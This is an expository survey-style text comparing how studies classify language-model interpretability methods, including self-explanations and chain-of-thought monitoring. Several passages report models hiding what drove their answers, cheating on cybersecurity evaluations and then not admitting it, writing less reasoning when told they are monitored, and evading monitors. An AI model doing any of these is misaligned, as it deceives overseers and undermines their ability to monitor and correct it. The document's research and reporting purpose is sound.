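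Access to a model's internals does not always help researchers. Barez and colleagues report that automated research agents gained no clear advantage from current mechanistic tools, such as activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They also say that writing instructions in the prompt often controls behaviour better than changing the activations.

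The main weakness of behavioural testing is that it cannot prove that a model lacks an ability, only that it has one. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, or score well because the test questions were in its training data. New tests can reduce these problems, just as the question 100 + 1 exposed the lookup program, but no finite set of tests can rule out every hidden behaviour.

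### What a mechanistic account can miss

Mechanistic analysis doesn't yet offer that guarantee either. Barez and colleagues say its explanations are often incomplete, because a study can identify a real causal pathway without finding the others that contribute to the same behaviour. Suppose the adding program also contained a rule to answer 0 when asked for 37 + 45. An analyst could explain the carrying step perfectly and never notice the rule.

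Researchers who find nothing dangerous therefore have to state how much of the model they examined. Barez and colleagues recommend limiting the claim to what was searched, for example that "no deception circuit was found" among the components and connections with the top 10% of attribution scores. Claiming that no such circuit exists would also require evidence about the rest of the model.

Most circuit methods explain the choice of one token, but a deceptive plan might unfold over thousands of tokens. The analysis also takes a lot of computation. Training cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic used in *Circuit Tracing*, can take thousands of GPU hours for a model with 9 billion parameters, and the largest models are much bigger.

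Researchers who use transcoders or sparse autoencoders also have the problem of studying a substitute for part of the model. A lookup table could copy the adding program's answers to all 10,000 sums, but inspecting it would reveal nothing about carrying. Barez and colleagues warn that a substitute for a language model may likewise match its output while computing it differently. Researchers can test for this by making matching changes inside the model and the substitute and checking whether both respond the same way.

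Finding the right mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour. Other parts of the model may compensate for a change to it, and an intervention that works on one model or task may fail on another. Barez and colleagues give the example of a medical chatbot that first tells a patient who has fainted to go to hospital, but backs down when the patient blames stress. A steering vector can make the chatbot more likely to stand by its advice. However, vectors made from one set of examples often work less well on related tasks, and the system gives no error message when a vector stops working, so developers would still have to test the chatbot's answers.

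## Where do explanations written by the model itself belong?

When a patient asks a chatbot why it recommended a hospital visit, it might reply that fainting can be a sign of a heart problem. This reply is output like any other, so a researcher who collects such replies is doing behavioural research. But the reply is also a claim about how the model reached its advice, and the textbook distinctions are poorly suited to classifying something that is both.

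A model's explanation of itself resembles a model-agnostic method because getting it takes only inputs and outputs. But a model-agnostic method should also work on any model, and a loan model that returns one number can't explain itself. The scope of a self-explanation can also be unclear. If a patient asks a chatbot how it handles medical questions in general, the reply describes the whole model, although it is a single output to a single prompt.

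### When the explanation is part of the calculation

The line between intrinsic and post-hoc explanations is hardest to draw when the reasoning comes before the answer. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can calculate for each token. A chain of thought gets around this limit by putting intermediate results into the text, where later steps can use them. For example, a model asked for 37 + 45 might first write "7 + 5 = 12, carry the 1, 3 + 4 + 1 = 8" and then answer 82.

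If the model needed those steps, a reader can follow part of the actual calculation, much as with a short decision tree, though the text still doesn't show how the network got from 7 and 5 to 12. The model could also have written the same text if it had already reached 82 before the first step, in which case the steps would have had no effect on the answer.

An explanation requested after the answer cannot have affected it. The model reads the question and its own answer and then writes a reason, and a different model could write the same reason from the same text. The original model may have an advantage if it is a decoder-only transformer, because its attention heads can use the vectors that produced the answer while it writes the explanation. But they may not do so, since a model trained to predict text may simply write the reason a person would give.

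People also use "natural-language explanation" for text that comes from somewhere else entirely:

| Kind of text | Writer | Needs the model's activations | Could have affected the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a separate explainer | Another model | No | Usually not |
| Chain of thought | The model, before answering | No | Yes |
| Explanation on request | The model, after answering | No | No |
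| Text decoded from activations | The model or a trained copy | Yes | No |

Patchscopes, which moves an activation into another prompt, belongs in the last row. The second prompt might list a few names with short descriptions and end in a placeholder. If the analyst fills the placeholder with the activation from the end of "LeBron James", the model may continue with a description of a basketball player. LatentQA also fine-tunes a copy of the model on activations paired with questions and answers about them, so that an analyst can ask about a new activation in ordinary language.

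Both methods can return more than the activation contains. A decoder that recognises James may add that he has won championships, a fact that comes from the decoder itself. As with probes, the analyst therefore has to check whether the model used the information, but decoded text also requires checking whether the activation contained it.

### Where the surveys put such text

Zhao and colleagues put explanations in words under fine-tuning and chain of thought under prompting, which roughly separates text written by another model from text written by the model itself. But one of their fine-tuning examples is work by Rajani and colleagues, in which explanations help with commonsense questions and so also shape the answers. And no class under prompting is devoted to reasons requested after the answer, as in the patient's case.

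*Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* (Singh, Inala and colleagues, 2024) gives explanations in words a much bigger role. It defines interpretation as extracting relevant knowledge from a language model about relationships in data or learned by the model. This covers both explaining the model and using it to explain a dataset. For explaining the model, the survey keeps the division into local and global, and puts chain of thought and explanations written after the answer under local, next to input attribution. It also puts retrieval-augmented generation there, in which a system looks up documents before it answers, because readers can then inspect the evidence it used. Global explanations can also be in words, for example when a language model describes what an attention head does.

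For Singh and colleagues, the main advantage of these explanations is that users can ask follow-up questions that a saliency map can't answer, such as why the model didn't choose option (A). They cite interviews in which doctors and policymakers strongly preferred explanations in the form of a dialogue. They also call hallucinated explanations the biggest challenge, and see chain of thought as a starting point for reducing them because, they argue, the answer follows more closely from the steps before it.

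Their preferred test is whether an explanation improves a real outcome for the people who use it. This is a sensible test of usefulness, but it can't replace a test of faithfulness, because a doctor might make a better decision after reading a sound medical argument that played no part in the model's answer.

Nejadgholi, Omidyeganeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Design and Evaluation of Prompt-Based Natural Language Explanations*, build a whole scheme around such text. They adapted it from an earlier synthesis of more than 70 surveys:

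| Component | What a designer has to specify |
|---|---|
| Context | Task, type of data, audience, goal of the explanation |
| Generation and presentation | Explainer model, its input, interactivity, type of output, form of presentation |
| Evaluation | Properties of the content, the presentation and the fit with the user, and the setting of the test |

Nejadgholi and colleagues give the example of a system that monitors drone footage for anything unusual, such as a bus on a bike path. The operator needs to know how the bus departs from the normal pattern. A developer wants to know how the model detected it, a field agent wants to know what to do about it, and an auditor wants to know whether the decision complied with policy. The older synthesis left out audience, and they are right to add it, because one model can write all four explanations.

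Nejadgholi and colleagues limit their scheme to post-hoc, model-agnostic and local explanations, and their definition excludes raw reasoning traces because these do not centre on communicating with a user. This keeps the textbook terms usable by leaving out the text that fits them worst. The scheme also has no category for whether the model being explained wrote the explanation. If the drone system classifies an image and a second model writes the reason, the second model has no access to the calculation, and an auditor would want to know that before reading the justification. The evaluation component includes correctness, defined as how accurately the explanation reflects the system's reasoning, but this is only one of 15 desirable properties, and they acknowledge that prompted explanations tend to favour plausibility over faithfulness.

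In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues spread the same kinds of text over several chapters. Their introspective orientation covers models that explain themselves. They list Patchscopes and LatentQA among methods for understanding intermediate representations, and they treat monitoring a model's written reasoning as a technique of pragmatic research. They generally exclude trained decoders from introspection because the explainer is technically a separate model, but they admit the line is blurry, since many of these decoders start as copies of the model they describe.

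### Reasons that leave out the cause

Researchers can test a written explanation by introducing a known influence on the model's answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by solved examples. They reordered the options in the examples so that the correct answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, including when it was wrong, and wrote reasoning that supported that answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points across the kinds of bias the researchers tried. They read 426 explanations for biased answers and found one that mentioned the bias.

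The explanations were incomplete, and a reader convinced by the reasoning would not know that the same model might answer differently if the examples were in another order.

Later models that had learned to reason at length did better, but still usually left out what had influenced their answers. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), in April 2025 Anthropic researchers gave two such models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers without mentioning the hints.

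However, an explanation can omit a hint and still describe reasoning that led to the answer. As Exame reports, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can influence the written steps without appearing in them. Suppose a hint points to option C, and the model looks for arguments for C, finds a good one and answers C. The argument did lead to the answer, although the reasoning never explains why the model started with C. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. The figures of 25% and 39% are therefore best read as how often models disclosed the hint. The share of reasoning that played no part in the answer could be much smaller than they suggest.

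Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute let us compare models' reasoning before an action with their explanations afterwards. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), the institute ran five leading models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated, for instance by looking up answers online. When asked afterwards, the models identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. In their chains of thought, some models wrote hardly any reasoning about the cheating step. Others reasoned about whether an action was cheating and then did it anyway, so their reasoning was informative even though it did not restrain them.

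### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic changed a model's chain of thought and checked whether its answer changed. They cut the reasoning short, inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there, reworded the reasoning, or replaced it with a row of dots. If the answer stayed the same after a cut or a mistake, it probably didn't depend on the written reasoning.

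The results varied widely between tasks. On a set of algebra problems, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of easier questions, mostly school science, it did less than 10% of the time. Rows of dots did not raise accuracy, so the benefit did not come just from having more tokens to calculate with. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, which is evidence against a hidden code in the exact phrasing. On most of the tasks, larger models depended less on their written reasoning.

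These experiments resemble activation patching, with a sentence in place of an activation. They show whether the text was needed, but text that wasn't needed can still be accurate. A model might add 37 and 45 within its layers by carrying a 1, then correctly write that it carried. Cutting the text would leave the answer, 82, unchanged, so the explanation would fail the test despite being true. Turpin's method has the opposite limitation, because a chain of thought can mention every planted hint and still have no effect on the answer.

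### Reasoning as something to monitor

By 2025, many safety researchers were asking the more modest question of whether a model's written reasoning shows signs that it intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, recommends monitoring the reasoning for such signs. The reasoning need not be a full account for this to work. For example, a monitor can catch an agent planning to delete a log file even if the text leaves out many other influences on the agent's decision.

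*Monitoring Monitorability* proposes three kinds of test for how much a monitor can learn from a model's written reasoning. In the first, researchers change the prompt in a way that changes the model's behaviour, as Turpin did, and check whether the reasoning reveals the change. In the second, they check whether the reasoning reveals how the model solved a task, and in the third, whether it reveals a property of the result, such as a fault in the code. In practical settings, monitors did better with the chain of thought than with the model's actions alone, and longer chains were typically more revealing.

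Extra text can also mislead a monitor. In one simulated security exercise that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation does not give the number of records or explain why detection fell, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The institute that ran the exercise warned that models from one family may share blind spots. That may partly explain the result, but the same pair of models did far better without the reasoning, which suggests that the monitor accepted some plausible excuses.

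Monitoring depends on how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, since it can omit steps it does not need to write down. It also depends on controllability, which is how well a model can alter its reasoning on instruction, for example by avoiding a topic. Developers can measure both. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that several leading models were surprisingly bad at altering their reasoning, which it considered good news because such models might also be unable to disguise their reasoning from a monitor.

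The good news did not last long. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives figures from OpenAI's later tests, for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Reasoning altered as instructed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

When researchers told Astra that they were monitoring its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less. Some of its successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained only tool commands and no reasoning. But in a large simulation of ordinary coding work, Astra produced about half as many serious warning flags as GPT-5.6 Sol, so a model can behave better on average while its reasoning becomes less useful as evidence.

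OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a November study by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, looks for the causes. Ability without a chain of thought improves as the base model's perplexity falls, and also with some changes to the architecture. Perplexity measures a model's average uncertainty when it predicts text. A value of 8 is equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase controllability, whereas the March study found that more post-training reduced it, so the effect probably depends on what the training rewards.

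Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents further evidence for the link with perplexity. The link is awkward for developers because pretraining aims to lower perplexity. It also fits what Lanham and colleagues saw three years earlier, when larger models relied less on their written steps.

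Training can push the other way. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards reasoning for being informative about the output. They measure this with mutual information, which for reasoning $C$ and output $Y$ is

$$I(C;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid C),$$

where $H$ is uncertainty in bits. Suppose a model answers yes or no equally often, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If a reader of the reasoning can predict the answer with 90% confidence, 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning supplied 0.53. The method improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning earlier training had made less revealing, including one that had learned to evade a monitor.

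High mutual information does not guarantee a good explanation, though, because a false justification that ends with "so the answer is yes" predicts the answer perfectly. Bakker and Anwar's other results are more reassuring on this point. In models with ordinary reasoning, the training also made unsafe responses easier to predict and the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

### The case for a separate class

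Chain of thought is the only method in these surveys that offers an intermediate stage of the model's computation in ordinary language that anyone can read and edit. Researchers can test a written step by changing a word and letting the model continue, whereas testing an attention head requires the model's parameters and a theory of what the head does. When a task is too hard for the model to solve within its layers, some of the calculation has to pass through the text. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that explanations may become more faithful when a task requires reasoning.

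Self-explanations can also contain hypotheses that an outsider would never think to test. An adding program that could describe itself might mention a special rule for 37 + 45. This hope rests on the privileged access hypothesis, which says that a model may have information about itself that is hard to recover from outside. Barez and colleagues offer some support, reporting that models trained to disclose hidden objectives could do so with high accuracy. Models can also reveal things unprompted in their written reasoning. In a November 2026 study that Exame describes, OpenAI looked for remarks by six models that they might be taking a test. These appeared in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, but in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions it analysed.

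The best argument for a separate class may be that these explanations can fail in ways that others don't. A model can learn to write reasoning that pleases its users or evades a monitor, whereas a Shapley value can mislead but is not written by the model for a reader. Barez and colleagues list four failures: invented reasons, badly calibrated confidence, answers that change with the wording of the question, and strategic misreporting. A survey that grouped self-explanations with LIME as a local method would give readers little warning of most of these failures.

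### The case for treating it as output

The opposing case is that self-explanations fall under behavioural interpretability, because they are text that a model produces in response to text, and researchers know how to study that. Turpin and colleagues found that the reasoning was unreliable by changing inputs and comparing outputs, without having to assume that the reasoning was an explanation. Calling it an explanation invites readers to believe it, which is risky when the writing is fluent.

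On this view, a self-explanation is a claim by a witness, and its value depends on what else supports it. Barez and colleagues propose four checks, which apply easily to a chatbot that says it recommended hospital because the patient had fainted:

| Check | Application to the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Intervention | Remove the fainting from the prompt, or change the matching activation, and see whether the advice changes |
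| Other methods | Use probes or circuit discovery to see whether the model represents and uses the fainting |
| Consistency | Ask for the reason again in different words and compare the replies |
| Calibration | Over many such reports, compare the model's stated confidence with how often the other evidence agrees |

The intervention check is the most informative because a model can consistently repeat a false reason. But this check can still mislead. If the patient had also mentioned chest pain, the chatbot might recommend hospital with or without the fainting, even though the fainting had contributed to the original advice. Removing each symptom separately, and then both together, would reveal this.

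Barez and colleagues recommend self-reports for suggesting hypotheses, deciding quickly what to investigate, and helping people work with a model. They consider self-reports insufficient for showing that a model has no hidden objective, for providing formal guarantees, or for cases where a model has a strong incentive to misreport. Training that makes the reports more accurate can also reduce a model's general ability.

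The behavioural view is the stronger one for explanations given after the answer. The text does not show whether the model drew on its earlier calculation, so researchers have to test the claim like any other. The view is less convincing for chain of thought. If editing a step changes the answer, that step has a causal role, which is lost when it is classified only as output. Such a step is more like an attention head than an explanation given after the answer, because researchers can read it, alter it and measure the effect, and they have to establish its importance separately for each task. Text decoded from activations belongs with probing, even when it reads as ordinary language, because the model never produced it in normal use.

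## Do the surveys put the same method in the same class?

The surveys disagree about how to classify unusual methods, such as a chatbot's account of its own reasoning, and also much older ones. The table shows where each scheme puts seven methods. It gives only clear placements, so some cells are empty.

| Method | Textbook | Zhao and colleagues | Luo and Specia | Ferrando and colleagues | Bereska and Gavves | Rai and colleagues | Barez and colleagues |
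|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Post-hoc, model-agnostic, local | Local: input attribution | Local: input attribution | Locating: input attribution | Behavioural | – | Input attribution |
| Probing | – | Global | Global | Decoding | Concept-based, also mechanistic | Features, targeted | Concept-based |
| Training data attribution | – | Local: examples | – | Locating: input attribution | Mechanistic: examples | – | Separate, not mechanistic |
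| Activation patching | – | – | Global: mechanistic | Locating: components | Mechanistic | Circuits | Mechanistic: circuits |
| Logit lens | – | – | Global: mechanistic | Decoding | Mechanistic | Features, open-ended | Mechanistic: decoding |
| Sparse autoencoders | – | – | – | Decoding | Mechanistic | Features, open-ended | Mechanistic: features |
| Representation engineering | – | Prompting: base models | – | Decoding | Concept-based | – | Concept-based |

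The other six methods are also post-hoc by the textbook definitions, because researchers normally apply them to trained models. Their scope often depends on the study, so the textbook column has no fixed entry for them.

No method has the same class in every survey, but many of the differences are only in wording. Ferrando and colleagues treat probing as a way to decode information, while Rai and colleagues treat it as a way to look for a chosen feature, and both descriptions are true. One way to identify such differences in wording is to describe a result without class names and see if the surveys would still agree on what researchers learned from it. In a few cases they would not, and the choice of class can then mislead readers about the evidence.

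### Two meanings of "local"

In textbooks, "local" is about how many predictions an explanation covers, while for Bereska and Gavves it is about how much of the network a method covers. A study can be local in either sense without being local in the other:

| | One prediction | Many predictions |
|---|---|---|
| One part of the model | Patching one attention head on one prompt | Finding the texts that activate one neuron |
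| The whole model | Computing SHAP scores for one answer | Drawing a partial dependence plot |

Textbooks use "local" for methods in the left column, and Bereska and Gavves use it for methods in the top row. Patching one head on one prompt and the partial dependence plot get the same label under both meanings, but each of the other two examples is local under only one.

Two surveys give studies of neurons opposite labels. In one such study, GPT-4 described neuron 131 in the fifth layer of GPT-2 as responding to citations, and the neuron's activity on a test passage matched that description. Zhao and colleagues classify this work as global, because they use the word for research on what individual components have encoded. Bereska and Gavves give individual neurons as their example of the local end of the scale. The surveys agree about what the neuron does, so they differ only in wording.

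Surveys can also use the same label for different reasons. Bereska and Gavves rate the logit lens as global, which fits its ability to follow a prediction through all of a model's layers. Luo and Specia also put it under global analysis, but their definition of global analysis concerns the knowledge encoded in the model's activations. An analyst who applies the logit lens to "The capital of France is" learns how the model arrives at one prediction, which is a local explanation in the textbook sense.

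Bereska and Gavves themselves use "local" in more than one sense. In a later chapter on research into trained models, they define local interpretability as explaining a model's decisions in particular instances. Many activation patching studies report averages over a large set of prompts, but a reader who applies this definition to the survey's earlier rating of activation patching as local might assume that every such study explains a single prediction.

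Ferrando and colleagues describe localising behaviour as finding the inputs, representations and components responsible for a specific prediction, and note in a footnote that other researchers commonly call this local explanation. A patching experiment on one prompt fits the textbook definition of that term. But their chapter on localisation also covers circuit discovery, and a circuit for a whole task explains more than one prediction. Luo and Specia classify causal tracing and the circuit for the task with two names as global, and Zhao and colleagues classify circuit research in general as global.

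The confusion is understandable because "localising" sounds like "local", but researchers can locate an attention head that a model uses in thousands of predictions. A description such as "one head, 1,000 prompts" would be more informative than either "local" or "global".

### SHAP as behaviour and as attribution

Bereska and Gavves cite Shapley's work and the paper that introduced LIME under behavioural methods, which treat the model as a black box. They reserve the attributional class for methods that use gradients to trace a prediction back to the inputs. The other surveys put both SHAP and gradient methods under input attribution.

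Bereska and Gavves draw a boundary close to the textbook one between model-agnostic and model-specific methods. It is useful to someone who can only send prompts to a model, because they can use the behavioural methods but cannot compute gradients. The broader class is more useful to someone who has full access and wants to compare ways of scoring the words in a prompt.

Even the surveys that agree on input attribution divide it differently. Ferrando and colleagues, like Luo and Specia, list LIME and SHAP as perturbation methods, which change the input and measure the effect on the output. Zhao and colleagues put them in a separate class for surrogate models, which are simple models that imitate a complex one. Kernel SHAP matches both descriptions because it runs the model with some inputs missing and then fits a linear regression to the results.

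Zhao and colleagues also contrast the two methods by writing that SHAP uses the entire dataset instead of building a local model for each instance. This is inaccurate for Kernel SHAP, which fits a new regression for every prediction it explains. The contrast might lead readers to think that SHAP gives a global explanation, although Zhao and colleagues list it as local.

The classes also suggest different views of how strong the evidence is. Bereska and Gavves write that behavioural methods lack "causal depth", whereas Ferrando and colleagues relate perturbation methods directly to causal interventions on components. The second view is more helpful for judging a single experiment. In the invented sentiment classifier example, deleting "not" from "not good" raised the output from 0.20 to 0.90. This is as much a causal effect as one produced by replacing an attention head's output, but it gives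 no information about the steps between input and output.

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network's computation matches a simpler causal model. Bereska and Gavves report that it unifies several existing methods, including LIME and explanations based on circuits. If one causal framework can describe both, LIME and circuit-based explanations differ mainly in where researchers intervene.

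### Different experiments called "probing"

The row for probing has a more serious problem, because the surveys do not always use the word for the same experiment. In most of them, probing means training a classifier on a model's activations. Zhao and colleagues include this, but they also describe "parameter-free" probing, in which researchers compare the probabilities that a model gives to correct and incorrect sentences. For example, they can test whether a model gives "Many girls insulted themselves" a higher probability than "Many girls insulted herself".

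This test uses no classifier or activations, and Bereska and Gavves class such comparisons as behavioural. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Marvin and Linzen as parameter-free probing, which they class as global explanation, while Barez and colleagues cite the same study among behavioural methods. Luo and Specia also use "probing" broadly, since their section on it includes asking a model factual questions in ordinary text.

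The two kinds of experiment can lead to different conclusions about a model, so it matters which one a survey means. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on what transformers know about syntax. On BLiMP, a set of paired English sentences like the ones about the girls, the median accuracy was above 85% for every kind of grammatical agreement. It was below 75% for several phenomena that depend more on meaning, such as whether "him" or "himself" is right in "Carlos said that Lori helped him".

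Studies that trained classifiers on activations showed no such pattern. Graichen and colleagues reviewed 147 of these studies and found that 85% reported recovering syntactic information, with little variation between phenomena. The comparison is rough because they recorded only whether each study reported success, mixed results or failure, and because positive results may be more likely to be published. It still fits the warning that a model can contain information without using it well. Pooling both kinds of experiment under "probing" would hide this difference.

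### The classes of representation engineering

Representation engineering appears in more unrelated classes than any other method in the table. Zhao and colleagues list it with in-context learning and chain of thought, as something to study in prompted base models. Bereska and Gavves classify it as concept-based. Ferrando and colleagues discuss steering under decoding, next to sparse autoencoders. Luo and Specia list a closely related method, which shifts the activations of certain attention heads towards truthfulness, among the uses of explanations.

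These choices make sense because the method has two steps. Researchers find a direction for a concept such as honesty, then move the model's activations along it. Finding the direction is a form of decoding, and moving the activations uses what they found. Zhao and colleagues instead classify the method only by the kind of model that researchers usually study with it.

The surveys also differ on whether to call the method mechanistic. Bereska and Gavves write that such interventions "don't operate via specific mechanisms", although they see them as a promising way to gain high-level causal understanding. Barez and colleagues count concept-based work as mechanistic when researchers combine it with interventions such as steering. Both surveys accept that steering can change a model's behaviour without revealing how the model normally produces it, so they disagree only about what a study must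 do to be called mechanistic.

### What a successful probe shows

Some disagreements remain even if we ignore the class names, including one about the transformer trained on the board game Othello. Luo and Specia describe research on it as revealing "nonlinear internal representations" of the board state. Researchers had found that a non-linear probe could recover the colours of the pieces from the model's activations much better than a linear one.

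Bereska and Gavves would interpret this pattern differently because they start from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent features as directions in activation space. If a complex probe succeeds where a linear one fails, they would conclude that the probe has learned to combine other features into the property, and that the model does not represent the property itself.

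A later finding supports their interpretation. The model tracks whether a piece belongs to the current player or the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. A direction for "mine" corresponds to black on Black's turn and white on White's turn, so a linear probe for black cannot rely on it. A non-linear probe can combine that direction with information about whose turn it is. The researchers' first result was correct, but what it showed about the model depended on an assumption about how models store information.

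This does not prove the rule always works. If a model stored a property in a way that no single direction captures, an analyst following the rule would wrongly conclude that the property was missing. Zhao and colleagues are more cautious about probes for syntax. They cite evidence that some successful probes rely on information about neighbouring words, and conclude that the validity of such probing needs further study.

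### Examples that activate a neuron or influence an answer

Training data attribution is another case where the class affects the conclusion. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used influence functions to estimate which training passages most affected a language model's outputs. Zhao and colleagues classify this work as local explanation by example. Bereska and Gavves cite it among "exemplar methods", which they say find real inputs that strongly activate particular neurons or layers.

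That description fits a different experiment. Suppose a model correctly answers that the capital of France is Paris. A travel article might activate some neuron more than any other text but have had no effect on this answer. An influence function would instead estimate how the answer would have changed if a passage had counted for more or less in training. The most influential passage might be a list of European capitals that barely activates the neuron.

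The distinction affects what researchers can learn from the results. Zhao and colleagues report that the most influential training passages better reflected the reasoning a question required in larger models, while in smaller models they were often unrelated in meaning to the question. A list of texts that activate a neuron could not show this difference in how models generalise from their training data.

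Ferrando and colleagues treat training data attribution as an extension of input attribution. The comparison is reasonable because both methods assign credit to pieces of data. But researchers can remove a word from a prompt and immediately rerun the model, whereas properly removing a training example requires retraining it. Influence functions avoid retraining by approximating its effect, so researchers need to check separately how good the approximation is.

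Barez and colleagues do not count influence functions as mechanistic. They note, however, that researchers introduced the method partly as a top-down complement to mechanistic work, aiming to connect the influence of data to the components responsible. The method could therefore support a mechanistic study, even though its scores alone do not describe a mechanism.

### Necessary and sufficient components

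The two directions of activation patching answer different questions. In the earlier example of two attention heads that both carry the information about France, the results depend on whether the model needs one head or both:

| What the model needs | One head replaced in the original run | One head restored in the altered run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head | Still answers "Paris" | Answers "Paris" again |
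| Both heads | Stops answering "Paris" | Still does not answer "Paris" |

If restoring a head brings "Paris" back, the head is sufficient in that setting. If replacing it makes "Paris" disappear, it is necessary. When there are two such heads, each is sufficient but not necessary if either one is enough, and necessary but not sufficient if the model needs both.

Bereska and Gavves explain this correctly in the text of their review, but they reverse the terms in a figure caption. According to the caption, putting altered activations into the original run reveals sufficient components. An analyst who followed it might find a head whose removal destroys the answer and conclude that it could produce the answer without the other one. The table of seven methods cannot show this kind of mistake, because "activation patching" is in the same class whichever way researchers do it.

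### Is mechanistic interpretability a third class?

Kadem and Zheng treat mechanistic interpretability as a third class, alongside inherently interpretable models and post-hoc methods, because its researchers reverse-engineer the algorithm a model has learned. They add that the classes can overlap and that one technique may serve several purposes.

Bereska and Gavves list 11 kinds of mechanistic method in a table, and 10 of them are post-hoc because researchers apply them after training. This suggests that mechanistic interpretability mostly belongs to the post-hoc class.

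The two surveys define "post-hoc" differently. Bereska and Gavves use it for methods applied after training, while Kadem and Zheng use it for explanations that describe a model's behaviour without necessarily revealing how it works. Removing an attention head from a trained network is therefore post-hoc for Bereska and Gavves but mechanistic for Kadem and Zheng, although they would agree on how and when to do the experiment.

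Kadem and Zheng classify plots of attention weights as post-hoc and the removal of attention heads as mechanistic. They have a good reason to separate the two. In experiments by Jain and Wallace, very different attention weights could produce the same predictions, so a plot does not show which weights the model depends on. Removing a head and measuring the effect tests more directly whether the model depends on that head.

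But this is a difference between observing and intervening, which does not match the boundary between post-hoc and mechanistic methods. SHAP, Kadem and Zheng's main example of a post-hoc method, intervenes by changing the input and measuring the effect. In Bereska and Gavves's table, 6 of the 11 mechanistic methods are observational, including probing, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders. Kadem and Zheng write that true mechanistic interpretability requires causal intervention, so they would have to exclude studies that use only observational methods.

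Barez and colleagues also require intervention for a method to count as mechanistic, but in their overview they give sparse autoencoders as an example and say that mechanistic methods reveal algorithms. They also warn that many of the features autoencoders extract may be illusory or have no causal role. The label is best read as describing what researchers hope to learn from the method, and showing that the model uses the features requires a separate test.

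Kadem and Zheng also distinguish the classes by scope. They say that post-hoc methods explain individual predictions, while mechanistic research investigates how models solve whole kinds of problems. But permutation importance, a post-hoc method, describes a model's behaviour over a dataset, and mechanistic researchers can trace a circuit for a single prompt.

Bereska and Gavves classify every method in their table as post-hoc except one, which they call intrinsic. It covers changes to a network's design or training that make the network easier to reverse-engineer. For instance, an activation function called the softmax linear unit increases the number of neurons that each respond to a single thing, but it makes other neurons harder to interpret. The method is intrinsic in the sense that the changes are made before or during training. It does not meet the textbook definition, because a network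 with this activation function still needs a lot of analysis, whereas a short decision tree can be understood by reading it.

Barez and colleagues distinguish constraints on a model's structure from constraints on what its parts mean. With structural constraints, such as a limit on the number of connections, researchers must still discover what the parts mean. A concept bottleneck model has constraints on meaning, because it must pass its computation through concepts that people chose in advance. For example, a bird classifier might have to predict wing colour and beak shape before it names the species. This is closer to intrinsic interpretability in the textbook sense, but the chosen concepts may leave out information needed for accurate predictions. Newer versions recover the accuracy by letting additional information through, but the named concepts then no longer account for everything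 that affects the prediction.

Barez and colleagues say that concept bottleneck models could also count as mechanistic, because people can change a concept directly and see how the output changes. Mechanistic research can therefore involve either a trained network or one designed to be understood. Bereska and Gavves are right that most mechanistic methods are post-hoc, but "post-hoc" describes when researchers use a method. Adding "mechanistic" as a third class beside "intrinsic" and "post-hoc" would mix timing with the kind of evidence.

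### One scheme applied to 140 papers

Most surveys illustrate their classes with chosen examples, so it is hard to tell how well the classes would fit a large body of research. Graichen and colleagues provide a rare test. They found 636 candidate articles through a keyword search and the references and citations of six earlier reviews, with a cut-off date of 31 July 2025. They kept 337 after excluding work without experiments on syntax and studies of other architectures, such as encoder-decoder models.

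They sorted these articles into behavioural, probing and mechanistic studies. An article counted as mechanistic if it investigated a model's internal dynamics, even if it also included behavioural tests or probes. There were 140 such articles, and Graichen and colleagues annotated them with an adapted form of the scheme by Bereska and Gavves:

| Dimension | Labels |
|---|---|
| Causal nature | Observational, interventional or both |
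| Phase | Before, during or after training |
| Locality | From single neurons to broad representations such as the residual stream |
| Method | The specific technique, mostly as the original researchers named it |

They left out comprehensiveness, which is probably the hardest of the original ratings to apply consistently. An annotator can usually tell from an article whether researchers changed an activation, but needs much more judgement to decide whether their account of a model is partial or complete.

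Most of the studies examine fully trained models at a global level. A fair number follow a model during training, and many examine both small and large parts of the network. "Global" is used here as in Bereska and Gavves's table, so the result does not show that most of these researchers explained their models as a whole. For example, a study of how the residual stream represents plural nouns would count as global, although it concerns only one grammatical property.

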